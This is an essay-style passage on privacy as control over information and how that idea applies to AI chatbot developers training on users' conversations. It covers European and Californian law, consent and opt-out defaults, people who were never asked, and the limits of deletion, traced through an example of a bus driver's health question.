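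### From thoughts to information

Alan Westin's *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) defined privacy as the claim of individuals, groups, and institutions to decide "when, how, and to what extent" others learn about them. The wording is close to Warren and Brandeis's 1890 statement that each person has the right to decide how far "his thoughts, sentiments, and emotions" are communicated.

The differences between Westin's definition and the 1890 sentence matter more than the likeness. In the 1890 sentence, the person is a kind of author, because thoughts and sentiments are things a person expresses. Westin wrote about information, and other people produce most of the information about a person, such as a doctor's notes, a bank statement or a bus company's record of sick days. He also added "when" and "how", so under his definition a patient who tells one doctor something has not decided anything about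 later disclosures. And he called privacy a claim, which people can make whether or not any court recognises it, while Warren and Brandeis were describing what they took to be existing law.

Like Warren and Brandeis's 1890 article, Westin's definition is limited to information "communicated to others". It therefore doesn't cover a company that collects data itself and later finds a new internal use for it, because the company communicates nothing to anyone else.

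The lawyer Charles Fried came to a similar view a year later in the *Yale Law Journal*. He defined privacy as "the control we have over information about ourselves", not simply other people's ignorance of us. A man alone on a desert island is unknown to everyone, but Fried thought it would be ironic to speak of his privacy, because he has nobody to whom he could grant or refuse anything. Fried argued that control matters even when the information is not embarrassing, because people build friendship and love partly by telling a few others what they do not tell everyone. A person who could not choose whom to tell would lose some of the means of having friends.

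### Rules for the record-keeper

In 1972 the US Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, Elliot Richardson, set up a committee on computerised records. Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation was its chair by the time it reported. Its members included Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who had written ELIZA, the first well-known chatbot, in the 1960s. Most members saw no great urgency at first, but their views changed as they heard more than 100 witnesses. The department published the committee's report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, in 1973.

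The committee quoted Westin and Fried but disagreed with them. It objected that their definitions give the individual a "unilateral" say, whereas a record usually serves both the person it describes and the organisation that keeps it. For example, a patient cannot dictate what a doctor writes but should have a say in what the hospital does with the notes. The committee called this relation "mutuality" and proposed a right to take part in decisions about what a record contains and who uses it.

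It turned this idea into five principles. No system of personal records may be secret. People must be able to find out what a record about them contains and how the organisation uses it. They must be able to stop information obtained for one purpose from being used for another without their consent. They must be able to correct the record. The organisation must ensure that the data are reliable enough for their intended use and take precautions against misuse.

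Of the committee's rules, the one about purposes governs later use. Warren and Brandeis had used the idea of a "restricted purpose" to show that a private communication was not a publication. The committee made the purpose binding, so an organisation could break the rule without publishing anything or passing the record to an outsider.

The committee suspected that people minded losing control over information more than how much organisations knew. It observed that people in a small town know a great deal about one another, yet a resident can feel secure there because neighbours know who the gossips are and can call them to account. Half the town may know about the driver's seizure, and she would know whom to confront, but she has no such recourse against a contractor who grades chats.

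The committee proposed separate safeguards for systems that organisations use only for statistics and research, since these are not meant to affect any particular person. An AI developer could argue that a training set is such a system. The argument doesn't extend to conversation logs or the assistant's memory, which shape the replies that one named person receives.

The committee wanted Congress to apply its code to every automated system of personal records, public or private, and to enforce it through criminal penalties and lawsuits. Congress instead passed the narrower Privacy Act of 1974, which bound federal agencies but left out most private companies. Creative Computing (1976), a magazine for computer hobbyists, explained that an agency now had to say whether giving information was voluntary and how it would use the answers, and that people could inspect and correct their own files.

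None of the five principles limits what an organisation may collect. The committee doubted that anyone could write general criteria for this, and only urged planners to ask whether they could reach the same goal without the data. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich democracies, went further in its privacy guidelines of September 1980. The first of their eight principles is that there should be limits to collection, and that organisations should obtain data lawfully and fairly and, "where appropriate", with the person's knowledge or consent. Organisations should also specify their purposes by the time they collect the data, and should not later use it in ways incompatible with those purposes unless the person consents or the law authorises it. The guidelines were not binding, but legislators around the world later used their vocabulary in statutes.

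### The census judgment

West Germany planned a census for 1983. The census law required residents to answer. It also let municipal officials compare the answers with their resident registers and pass some of the data to other authorities. Many people threatened a boycott, and some filed complaints with the Federal Constitutional Court. The court ruled on 15 December 1983, exactly 93 years after Warren and Brandeis's article appeared.

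The judges started from the constitution's protection of human dignity and the free development of personality. They reasoned that people who cannot tell what others know about them may stop acting freely. Someone who expects the authorities to record attendance at a meeting may stay at home. The harm therefore begins before anyone publishes or misuses a file, and it affects public life as well as the individual. The court also held that under automatic data processing no item of personal data is trivial any longer, because its significance depends on what other data officials can combine it with. The Ohio judges had taken the opposite view of a subscription list eight years earlier.

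The court derived from this a right of "informational self-determination", a person's power to decide, in principle, on the disclosure and use of his or her personal data. By covering use, the right closes the gap in Westin's definition. The words "in principle" allow for exceptions, as "ordinarily" did in "The Right to Privacy" in 1890. The court held that no one has absolute control over their data, because people live among others and information about them also describes a shared social world. A statute may override a person's decision if it serves an important public interest, states the purpose clearly and goes no further than necessary. On that basis the court upheld most of the census law but struck down the rules that combined census answers with municipal records. The government held the census in 1987.

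This was as strong a statement of privacy as control as any court had made, and it already contained the committee's point about mutuality. The judgment concerned a state that could compel people to answer. A company that offers a free service does not compel anyone in that sense, so it is unclear how much of the court's concern applies to such a company.

### European and Californian law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, regulates personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. An organisation may use personal data on any of six grounds: the person's consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or the organisation's own legitimate interests unless the person's interests outweigh them. A hospital can therefore read an unconscious patient's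 file without asking, and an employer can report wages to the tax office even if the employee objects. Medical data need a further justification, such as explicit consent or the provision of care.

Many of the regulation's rights give people some control over their data once an organisation has it. They can ask for a copy, have mistakes corrected, ask for erasure in some circumstances, and object to processing based on legitimate interests. If they object, the organisation must stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue.

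Much of the GDPR, though, imposes duties that apply whatever the person chose. An organisation must collect no more data than its purpose requires, keep them in identifiable form no longer than necessary and protect them against loss and intrusion. It must assess the risks before using data in ways likely to put people at high risk, and it must normally report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours. A hospital that left its files on an open server would break the law even if every patient had agreed to it in writing. Regulators can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

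Purpose limitation forbids using data for an incompatible new purpose unless the person consents to that purpose. But consent does not excuse the hospital from the rules on security or on collecting too much data. Those rules protect people who never read the form, and they still apply when someone would happily have waived the protection.

By contrast, California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, which voters strengthened in 2020, does not require a business to have a legal ground before it collects personal information. The business must give notice, and it may then proceed until the consumer acts. Consumers can ask to see, correct or delete their information, and can tell the business to stop selling it or sharing it for targeted advertising. The business needs permission before a sale only if the consumer is under sixteen.

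The right to stop a sale was written with data brokers and advertisers in mind. It fits chatbots poorly, because a developer that trains its own model on its users' conversations has not obviously sold those conversations to anyone. Since 2023 the Californian statute has also required that collection, use and retention be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose, a duty like those in European law. A critic of training would have to rely on this provision, which leaves much for regulators and courts to decide.

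### Four conditions of control

Westin's definition, the German court's and much of the legislation rest on the idea that the individual decides, but they contain much less about what has to be true for a decision to be the individual's own. Suppose, for example, that the bus driver sees a neurologist about her seizure and the hospital asks whether it may use her medical file for purposes beyond her treatment.

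A patient signs a form about "improving services", and the hospital gives her file to a company that helps insurers set their prices. She signed the form, but she never made a decision about insurers. To control her file, she has to know who will receive it, what they will do with it and roughly how long they will keep it, but she doesn't need to understand the hospital's database. The 1973 US advisory committee on personal data systems was right to put its rule against secret systems first, because nobody can object to a use they have never heard of.

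A better form would solve that problem and might leave another. If the hospital states its plans plainly but treats only patients who agree, and the next neurologist is three hours away, she will understand what she is giving up and sign anyway. The committee observed that people often have to surrender some control or forgo the service. It saw nothing inherently unfair in trading some privacy for a benefit, provided that both sides help to set the terms. So she must be able to refuse without serious hardship, though refusing may still inconvenience her. She has a real choice if refusing means a second form or a few minutes' delay, but not if it means going without treatment. People will disagree about many cases in between, where the answer depends on how badly she needs the service and whether she can get it elsewhere.

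Suppose next that she agreed at twenty-five, when she worked in an office and the seizures seemed to be behind her. At forty she drives a bus, and she could lose her job over the same entry. The committee noted that the importance of privacy to any one person changes with time, place and age. A permanent decision can't follow those changes, so she must be able to change her mind. If she can never withdraw the file, she loses control of it once she signs. An irrevocable gift, such as a painting, can also be an exercise of control, but the painting doesn't continue to reveal information about its donor, as her file does. Withdrawing can't undo a study that researchers have already published, but the hospital must stop using her file from then on.

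The last failure is perhaps the most common. She understands the request and refuses without penalty, and the receptionist ticks a box. But the research department never looks at the box, and a laboratory that received a copy of her file last year is never told, so her refusal has no effect. Her decision has to bind the hospital, its staff and anyone the hospital gave the file to, and somebody has to be able to find out if they ignore it, and make them comply. The committee wanted penalties and the right to sue for much the same reason. It thought that without them, individuals would have a say only if the organisation was willing to give them one.

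In each of these stories the hospital could meet the other three conditions and still leave her without control, so all four are necessary. Even together they don't guarantee a good result, because she may decide badly, or her file may record that her mother has epilepsy, though nobody asked her mother. Most patients never make such decisions, because doctors have to keep their secrets whether or not they ask. The four conditions matter for uses the duty doesn't cover and for services that have no such duty.

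### Is privacy the same thing as control?

Woodrow Hartzog, who teaches privacy law, reports in *The Case Against Idealising Control* (2018) that his students most often define privacy as control over personal information, and that most people in industry and policy think of it the same way. Philosophers have found two cases that are awkward for this definition, for opposite reasons.

The philosopher William Parent described a man who freely tells a friend everything about himself, however intimate. On the simplest control theory, the man has as much privacy as before because he chose to share the information, a conclusion Parent thought absurd. In *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, Macnish (2018) gives the example of leaving his diary in a coffee shop and returning half an hour later to find it on the table of a stranger, who picked it up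 to keep it safe and has not opened it. He argues that he lost control of the diary but did not lose any privacy. Macnish concludes that privacy concerns access, and that a person loses it when somebody actually gets at the information.

Control theorists have answers to both. Julie Inness, whom Macnish treats as their most thorough defender, denied that confiding in someone reduces one's privacy. On her account, a person who shows a friend a private letter has let the friend into their private life. Macnish says instead that the person gives up some privacy and gains intimacy, which is worth more. It is hard to see what evidence could settle this, since both accounts fit what happens when friends confide in each other.

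*A Defense of Privacy as Control* (Menges 2020) discusses the philosopher Peter Railton, who described his own depression to his colleagues in a 2015 lecture and let others put the text online. Railton knew what he was doing and why. Menges finds it far from obvious that Railton had less privacy afterwards, since one could also say that he shared something private with his profession. Menges does not extend this to everyone who reveals everything about themselves on the internet. He argues that people who do not understand how a platform works lack full control over what they do there, so they can lose privacy through their own actions. Even a defender of the control theory therefore agrees that typing something voluntarily is not enough for full control. A chatbot user who believes that a conversation disappears when the window closes lacks that control and can lose privacy in the same way.

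Menges answers the diary example with a story from John Locke. A man stays in a room because he enjoys the company, and does not know that the door is locked. He stays of his own will, though he could not have left. By analogy, Menges argues, a person can control information without being able to prevent others from learning it, as long as it would reach them only because the person chose to reveal it. He calls this source control. Nothing in the diary reached anyone, so its owner kept both this kind of control and his privacy.

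Critics suspect that such repairs concede the argument to the rival access theory. In *An Indirect Argument for the Access Theory of Privacy*, Mainz considers what he calls negative control, which, roughly, a person loses only when someone else gains access. This version handles both the confessor and the diary, but it gives the same verdicts as the access theory. Mainz accepts that source control avoids this problem but rejects it on other grounds.

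Part of the disagreement may come from treating privacy and the right to privacy as the same thing. Glancy points out that Warren and Brandeis claimed to have found a *right* to privacy, and saw privacy itself as a condition that a person may have or lack. The diary's owner kept that condition by luck, because the stranger was honest. A right to privacy is supposed to make privacy depend less on luck, and giving people control is one way to do that. If so, the access theorists can be right about what privacy is, and the four conditions can still be a sensible test of how well someone's privacy is protected.

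### A conversation log that nobody reads

The theories disagree about whether the driver loses privacy if her message sits in her account history for years and no person ever opens it. Macnish discussed a similar case, in which American and British intelligence agencies collected records of people's phone calls and internet use in bulk and analysts never read most of them. He held that the unread records involved no loss of privacy. Source control implies the same, since nothing has reached anyone against the person's will. Only the simple theory, which defines privacy as an effective say over who can learn something, implies that the driver loses privacy as soon as the company can open the file.

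Macnish still considers bulk collection harmful. People who have lost control of their data are vulnerable and have reason to feel so, and this may harm them more than an actual intrusion would. The risk that somebody will look at the data also increases. Since people usually cannot find out whether anyone has looked, Macnish thinks it prudent for them to behave as though someone has. The German judges had described the same behaviour in people who stay away from meetings.

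His point applies even more strongly to the log than to the diary. The diary came back after half an hour, and its owner learned that nobody had read it. The driver gets no such assurance, and the risk that somebody will open the log grows the longer it is kept. If, for illustration, the chance of that were one in a thousand each month, it would be about 6% over five years. A company that keeps logs longer therefore increases the risk even if it changes nothing else.

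Locke's locked room is also less reassuring than Menges needs it to be, because the man inside is content only until he wants to go home. Similarly, the driver may not mind the log until she applies for a new licence or falls out with her employer, and only then find out whether she can do anything about it.

Neither theory was designed for training, where the only reader may be a program. If access requires a human mind, training on the driver's message doesn't reduce her privacy unless the model later reveals some of it to a person. If software counts as a reader, she lost privacy as soon as ChatGPT processed her question, which is what she asked it to do. She would probably object to something neither answer covers, the company's use of a question about her health to build a product. The 1973 rule on purposes was written to address this kind of objection, which concerns how the message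 was used rather than who saw it.

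## Whether users can consent to training on their conversations

When the bus driver opened her ChatGPT account, she accepted OpenAI's terms. Whether she also agreed to let the company train a model on her question about the seizure depends on the first two conditions of control, which are that she knew what she was deciding and could have refused without serious hardship. European law includes both in its definition of consent, but developers can mostly avoid having to meet it.

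### What European law counts as consent

Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, expressed through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under Article 7, the organisation must be able to prove that the person agreed. If it asks for consent in a document that covers other things, the request must stand apart and use plain language. The person may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing was. When a court decides whether someone agreed freely, it must pay close attention to whether the organisation refused its service to people who rejected a use of their data that the service did not need.

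Consent to the use of personal data "to improve our services" would probably not be "specific", since that phrase could cover anything from fixing a bug to training next year's model. If a chatbot shut out everyone who refused training, its users' consent would probably not be "freely given".

The regulation's preamble says that silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes are not consent. The EU's Court of Justice applied this in 2019 to Planet49, a company that ran an online lottery. Its entry form had a pre-ticked box that allowed advertising cookies. The court held that players who entered without unticking the box had not consented, because nobody could tell whether they had noticed it.

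Anthropic's August 2025 pop-up had the same weakness. Field's *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* described a large Accept button and, in smaller print, a training toggle that was already on. A European who clicked Accept without reading further did what the lottery players had done, and European law would not treat that as consent to training. Anthropic could still train on the chats if it had another legal basis.

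### Training without asking

Developers usually claim a legal ground other than consent. King and colleagues found that every company whose policies referred to the GDPR relied on legitimate interests, which require no agreement but give people a right to object. OpenAI's European policy lists a legal basis for each purpose. The company relies on its contract with the user to answer prompts, on consent to personalise ads from past chats, and on the legitimate interests of itself, third parties and "broader society" to train its models. All three purposes cover the content of users' chats. OpenAI therefore has to ask a European user before it uses an old conversation to personalise an ad, but does not ask before it uses the same conversation to train a model.

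The difference probably goes back to a 2023 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that users of a free social network cannot reasonably expect its operator, Meta, to use their data for personalised advertising without their consent. The court also doubted that "product improvement" could outweigh users' interests, given the scale of Meta's processing. Training looks a lot like product improvement, but the court has not ruled on training with chats. The 2023 case also concerned data that Meta had gathered from other websites and apps and linked to people's accounts, which is more intrusive than keeping what they typed into Meta's own service.

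The fullest guidance comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators. In September 2024, Ireland's regulator, which supervises many of the American companies, asked the EDPB how a developer should justify relying on legitimate interests. In response, the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out three tests that a developer must pass in turn.

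The developer must first have a legitimate interest, one that is lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. This condition is easy to meet, since the board gives developing a conversational agent as an example.

The developer must then need the personal data. The board asks whether the use would achieve the aim and whether some less intrusive method would achieve it "just as effectively". If a model that involves no personal data would do, the developer may not use any. Anthropic's history weakens the case that developers need users' chats. Claude was already one of the leading chatbots in December 2024, when Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* reported that the company did not train on consumer or business customers' data by default. A developer could answer that Claude would have been better with the chats, or that the few people who volunteer theirs are not typical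 users. Either may be true, but outsiders have little evidence on how much consumer chats improve a model.

The last step is a balancing test, which weighs the developer's interest against the user's interests, including what the board calls "retaining control over one's own personal data". Regulators should consider how revealing the data are, how much the developer collects, whether children are involved and what could happen to people as a result. They should also ask what users reasonably expect, given their relationship with the company, the nature of the service, the privacy settings, and whether the data change only this user's service or the model that everyone uses. According to the board, a line about training in a privacy policy does not prove that users expect training, and neither does meeting all the GDPR's disclosure rules.

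The driver surely expects ChatGPT to use her question in order to answer it, but she may not expect it to become training material. As more people hear that chatbots learn from conversations, a developer can more easily argue that users expected this use, even if none of them ever agreed to it.

If the balance goes against a developer, it can add safeguards beyond what the GDPR already requires. The board's examples include masking names, waiting between collection and training so that people have time to object, and offering an unconditional opt-out before training starts. The right to object in Article 21 is weaker than an unconditional opt-out, because the person has to give reasons relating to their own situation and the company may continue if it shows compelling grounds. The switches in ChatGPT and Claude exceed this legal minimum by letting users turn training off without explaining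 why.

The driver's question is a harder problem because it concerns her health. Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of health data without a further justification from its own list, which does not include legitimate interests. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, the ban covers the whole set. OpenAI's table does not treat health data separately. OpenAI's Privacy Filter looks for names, numbers and the like, so it would presumably leave in the word "seizure".

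In May 2025 a German appeal court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. For the purposes of an urgent hearing, it accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. But training on public posts is much easier to justify than training on private chats.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. A new Article 88c of the GDPR would clarify when companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI systems. According to a Council of the EU working paper, the proposed safeguards included an unconditional right to object and greater transparency. Another amendment would add an AI exception to the ban on using sensitive data.

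Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that a Council compromise text of 15 April 2026 rejected the new article. On 21 October, however, the member states announced a common position that included it, in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The article, now numbered 88bis, would let companies process personal data on the basis of legitimate interests when they develop or operate an AI system. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, points out that developers already do this and that the rule would write a disputed practice into law. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the governments kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow, and would allow sensitive data in AI training under new safeguards.

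The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, called the agreement a "digital expropriation". noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that the text would presume that a company's interest outweighs the user's whenever AI is involved, and that it would cover decades-old data and people who never used the company's products. noyb also says the Council's safeguards mostly refer to existing duties, such as the ordinary right to object. If that is correct, the unconditional right to object in the Commission's draft is gone.

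Whether noyb is right about the presumption depends on how courts would read the article. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Article 6 of the GDPR would remain the legal basis, and Article 6 contains the balancing test. A court could therefore hold that a developer still has to weigh the user's interests. It could equally conclude that lawmakers would not have bothered to add the article if they had wanted nothing to change. (noyb also wrote that Germany had supported the agreement, whereas Rudl reports that Germany voted against it along with Austria and Estonia.)

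None of this is law yet. Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which negotiations with the Council can start. Members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. In early October, Stroebele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) described the camps in the Parliament as still far apart.

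### Notice and opt-out in the United States

American law mostly requires companies to publish what they do with personal data and leaves customers to object. California's statute works this way, and King and colleagues count nineteen more states that have passed consumer privacy laws since it took effect. Some of those states, including Virginia and Colorado, do require consent before a business processes sensitive data such as a health diagnosis. There is no general federal privacy law.

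The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has some power over companies that change their terms, because it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading course. Gateway had promised not to share its customers' details, then rewrote its policy and rented out details it had collected under the old one. In February 2024, FTC staff applied the same reasoning to AI. They warned that a company may break the law if it starts using customers' data for AI training and discloses this only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. This is staff guidance and has not been tested against a chatbot company. When King and colleagues published their 2025 study, they knew of three FTC cases against companies that had trained AI on personal information, none of them against a large language-model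 developer.

The rule targets secrecy, so it is useful but narrow. Anthropic's 2025 change would probably satisfy it, because Anthropic announced the change, gave existing users several weeks to choose, and applied the new terms only to new or resumed chats. But if a user wrote about a divorce in 2024 and reopens the conversation two years later to ask a follow-up question, the old messages come under the new terms too.

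### What users read and what they leave switched on

Notice can only inform people who read it. McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated that an American would need roughly 244 hours to read the policy of every website they visited in a year. A typical policy had about 2,500 words and took ten minutes to read, and people visited nearly 1,500 sites.

Few people try to read the policies they agree to. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 university students to join a fictitious social network. Its privacy policy would have taken about half an hour to read, but 74% of the students skipped it, and the rest spent an average of 73 seconds on it. The terms of service included clauses that gave users' data to their employers and required users to hand over their first-born child, and 98% of the students missed them.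 The students had little at stake and may have been more careless than usual, but people in a hurry to get an answer from a chatbot probably aren't much more patient.

Turow, Hennessy and Draper (2018) reviewed national surveys from 2003 to 2015 and found that most Americans misunderstood the phrase "privacy policy". Many thought that a site with a privacy policy would not share their information without permission.

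Because so few people read the details, the default setting matters a great deal. Utz and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, varied the cookie notice on a German website in three field experiments with more than 80,000 visitors. Highlighting the "accept" option or ticking boxes in advance strongly affected visitors' choices. They estimated that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively agree to third-party cookies if the notice listed each purpose and left every box empty. In an experiment with 40 people, Nouwens and colleagues (2020) found that removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised the consent rate by more than 20 percentage points.

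These results do not carry over exactly to chatbots. Third-party cookies give a visitor almost nothing in return, while a ChatGPT user might want a better ChatGPT. Someone who uses a service daily also has more chances to find a setting than a visitor trying to dismiss a banner. Still, the experiments show that how a company asks can largely determine the answer. King and colleagues expect most chatbot users to leave training on unless the company clearly prompts them or makes refusing very easy. They also object to the label on OpenAI's switch, "Improve the model for everyone", because it suggests that refusing is selfish.

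Studies of chatbot users are smaller and cover attitudes and beliefs more than settings. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. Of these, 82% rated their conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for email or social media posts. Nearly half had still discussed their health with ChatGPT. Participants also judged invented scenarios that varied who received the data, for what purpose and on what terms. They found a data flow more acceptable with informed consent and with identifying details removed, but it mattered little whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company.

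Kwesi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 Americans who used general chatbots for mental health support. Some wrongly believed that the privacy rules for licensed therapists also protected their chats. The sample is too small to show how common this belief is, but anyone who holds it has not made an informed decision about training, because they think the law already prevents it.

The share of users who switch training off would be the most useful figure, but the developers' policies do not include it. A low share would be hard to interpret, because users might be happy to contribute or might never have seen the setting.

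### Why care may not be enough

The American law professor Daniel Solove argued in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that managing one's own privacy fails even for diligent people. People do not read privacy notices, do not understand the ones they read, and often lack the background knowledge to judge what the notices mean for them. Other obstacles would remain even for a perfectly rational reader. Too many organisations hold data about each of us for anyone to deal with them one by one. Pieces of information that are harmless alone can be revealing when combined. Any harm may also come years later, from a use that nobody could have considered when they consented.

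The argument that there are too many privacy policies to read is weaker for chatbots than for websites, because most people use only one or two chatbots. They could probably read the terms for both in an evening, even though the relevant information is spread over several documents.

The point about combining conversations is stronger. Over two years the driver might ask ChatGPT about her shift pattern, a recipe, her sister's wedding and the side effects of a drug. She could sensibly decide that each question was safe to send, but she never gets to decide whether to share the whole collection, which by then describes her better than many of her friends could.

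The most serious difficulty with consent is that companies may later use conversations in new ways. Under its terms in December 2024, Anthropic did not train on chats by default, but nine months later it announced that it would. ChatGPT had no advertising when it launched in 2022, and OpenAI can now use past chats to personalise ads for people on its cheaper plans. Users could not have known about these uses when they wrote their messages, because the companies had not yet announced them.

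One reply is that a company can ask again when its plans change. Anthropic did so before it began training on conversations by default, and OpenAI asks Europeans before it personalises their ads. Asking again avoids most of the surprise, as long as the new request covers old conversations and people pay attention when they answer. It also adds to the number of notices people have to read, which was Solove's original complaint.

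Solove called the problem a dilemma because the alternative to consent is for the state to forbid uses that some people would gladly accept. His later article *Murky Consent* (2024) proposed that the law keep privacy consent but treat most of it as a partial fiction, which gives a company only limited permission and leaves it with duties towards the person. This seems about right for a chat. The driver's click shows that she wants to use ChatGPT, and it may show that she tolerates some uses of her messages, but it can't show much more.

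### What refusing costs

Developers have a better case on the second condition. The driver can switch off training in ChatGPT and keep using it with her chat history intact. Anthropic lets users change their choice at any time, and its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* states that they control whether it uses their conversations to improve its models. But Anthropic's policy, as ConductAtlas quotes it, lets the company use chats for model improvement after an opt-out if it has flagged them for safety review or the user has reported them. Still, users don't have to choose between privacy and the service, unlike the patient whose next neurologist was three hours away.

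Anthropic's pop-up, which every existing user had to answer, also informed people. Some who clicked "off" must have learned from it that training on chats was possible. If the toggle had started in a neutral position and users had been required to choose before proceeding, the pop-up would have come close to meeting the European standard.

There are good reasons to want users to consent to training. Anthropic told its users that their chats would make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. Fewer mistaken flags would help protect privacy, since Anthropic keeps flagged chats for longer. The company also expected its models to improve at coding, analysis and reasoning. Its *Model training notice* describes research that the company publishes for others to use, on what makes models more likely to give harmful, biased or inaccurate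 answers. Microsoft argues that a wider range of real conversations helps its Copilot serve regional languages and cultures.

These benefits are real, and people who refuse share in them. They are a reason to ask everyone for consent, perhaps persuasively, but a weaker reason to assume it, because one person's refusal has almost no effect on the developer. If so many people refused that the models got worse, that would be evidence that users value the improvement less than developers think.

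Refusing is harder when the purpose is advertising. In October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chats about hiking might see ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about health, religion, politics or sexual orientation to choose ads, and the change did not at first apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Elsewhere, Meta gave users no setting to exclude their AI chats, so the only sure way to refuse was to stop talking to the assistant.

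OpenAI gives Europeans more choice. People on its Free and Go plans can agree to personalised ads, accept generic ones, use a free version without ads that has tighter usage limits, or pay for a higher plan. Most people could tolerate the tighter limits. But OpenAI still chooses the generic ads using the current chat, the user's location and the time of day, and relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis. A user who refuses personalised ads and asks for help comparing second-hand cars may therefore see an ad for a car dealer.

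### People who were never asked

Even a perfect consent form would get consent only from the user. The colleague whose heart condition the driver mentioned has not agreed to anything and has had no chance to refuse. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah et al., 2024), a study of real conversations with OpenAI's models, found personally identifiable information in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. People often translate letters and emails that someone else wrote, so a good part of this information was probably about other people.

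European law protects the colleague in principle. The GDPR exempts private individuals who handle data for personal or household purposes, so the driver does not breach it by mentioning him, but the exemption does not cover OpenAI. A company that gets someone's personal data from another person normally has to inform the person the data is about, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. OpenAI could hardly trace "a colleague on my route", and to do so it would have to learn more about him. He also has a right to object, but he cannot use it because he does not know that the message exists. The EDPB notes that, in the balancing test, people's expectations may differ when a company received their data from a third party. A developer should find it harder to justify training on what the driver wrote about her colleague than on what she wrote about herself, but both are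 in the same message.

Address books are a simpler case of the problem. If a ChatGPT user connects their contacts, OpenAI uploads the information, checks which contacts already use its services and tells the user if others sign up later. OpenAI's table lists its contract with the user and the legitimate interests of OpenAI and third parties as the legal bases for this. A friend who does not use ChatGPT has no such contract and may never know there was an upload to object to.

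King and colleagues add that models trained on enough personal data can infer things about people who have never used them. Asking for consent does little to prevent this, because an inference about one person may be based entirely on data that thousands of others agreed to share.

Children are asked to consent, but it is doubtful whether their consent should count. King and colleagues hold that children cannot legally consent to training, but the law depends on the child's age and country. Where a company relies on consent to offer an online service to a child, the GDPR requires a parent's authorisation below the age of sixteen, and lets each country lower the limit to thirteen. A fourteen-year-old can therefore consent alone in some European countries but not in others. American federal law requires a parent's verifiable consent before an online service knowingly collects data from a child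 under thirteen.

OpenAI requires users under eighteen to have a parent's permission. It also estimates users' ages and lets parents link their accounts to a teenager's and manage certain settings. But a teenager can claim to have permission without having it. Google's 2025 opt-in for teenagers at least required them to take an action.

A developer that relies on legitimate interests to train on a teenager's chats does not have to ask a parent, because the GDPR's rule on parental authorisation applies only to consent. Under the GDPR, companies must still give particular weight to children's interests, and the Court of Justice singled children out when it doubted that product improvement could justify Meta's processing.

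## What deletion and opting out can reach

The third condition of control is that people can change their minds. A teenager who allows training at fourteen may regret it at twenty, and the bus driver may regret her question about the seizure within a month. A chatbot user can act on a change of mind by deleting a conversation or switching off training. Each works on some copies of a message but not others, depending on dates the user cannot see.

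### One conversation over fifty days

Suppose the driver sends her message on day 0, while ChatGPT's training setting is on. On day 10 OpenAI separates the conversation from her account, filters out names and numbers, and copies it into a training set. She deletes the conversation on day 20. On day 30 she finds the training setting and turns it off.

Deletion works best on the log. OpenAI promises Europeans to remove a deleted conversation from its systems within 30 days. The log should therefore disappear by day 50, unless the company needs it for security or a court orders the company to keep it.

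The memory is stored separately from the chat, and OpenAI's policy lists deleting each as a separate step. If the driver deletes only the chat, the note "has had a seizure; drives a bus" can therefore remain, and she may not know it exists. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health information in ChatGPT's logs and memory, reports that the software saves health details without any explicit instruction from the user, and that the condensed notes keep a disproportionate share of the riskiest facts, such as diagnoses.

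The copy in the training set remains after both her deletion and her opt-out. OpenAI's 30-day deletion promise does not cover content that "has already been de-identified and disassociated from your account", which in this example happened on day 10. Switching off training on day 30 doesn't affect the copy, because OpenAI applies that choice only to new conversations. The policy sets no date for discarding the copy, and these rules would not stop OpenAI from using it to train a new model on day 300.

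If OpenAI had already trained a model on the copy, her message slightly changed the model's weights, and the policy offers no way to reverse that.

She would have done better to act on day 5, but only if she chose the right action. If she had switched off training and kept the chat, she would have been relying on a promise about new conversations, and hers was already five days old. If she had deleted the chat, OpenAI would probably never have copied it. Even this is uncertain, because removal can take 30 days and the policy does not specify whether "already" refers to the day she presses delete or the day the company carries out the deletion. In practice she also would not know to act before day 10, because the policy does not state how long after a conversation OpenAI copies it.

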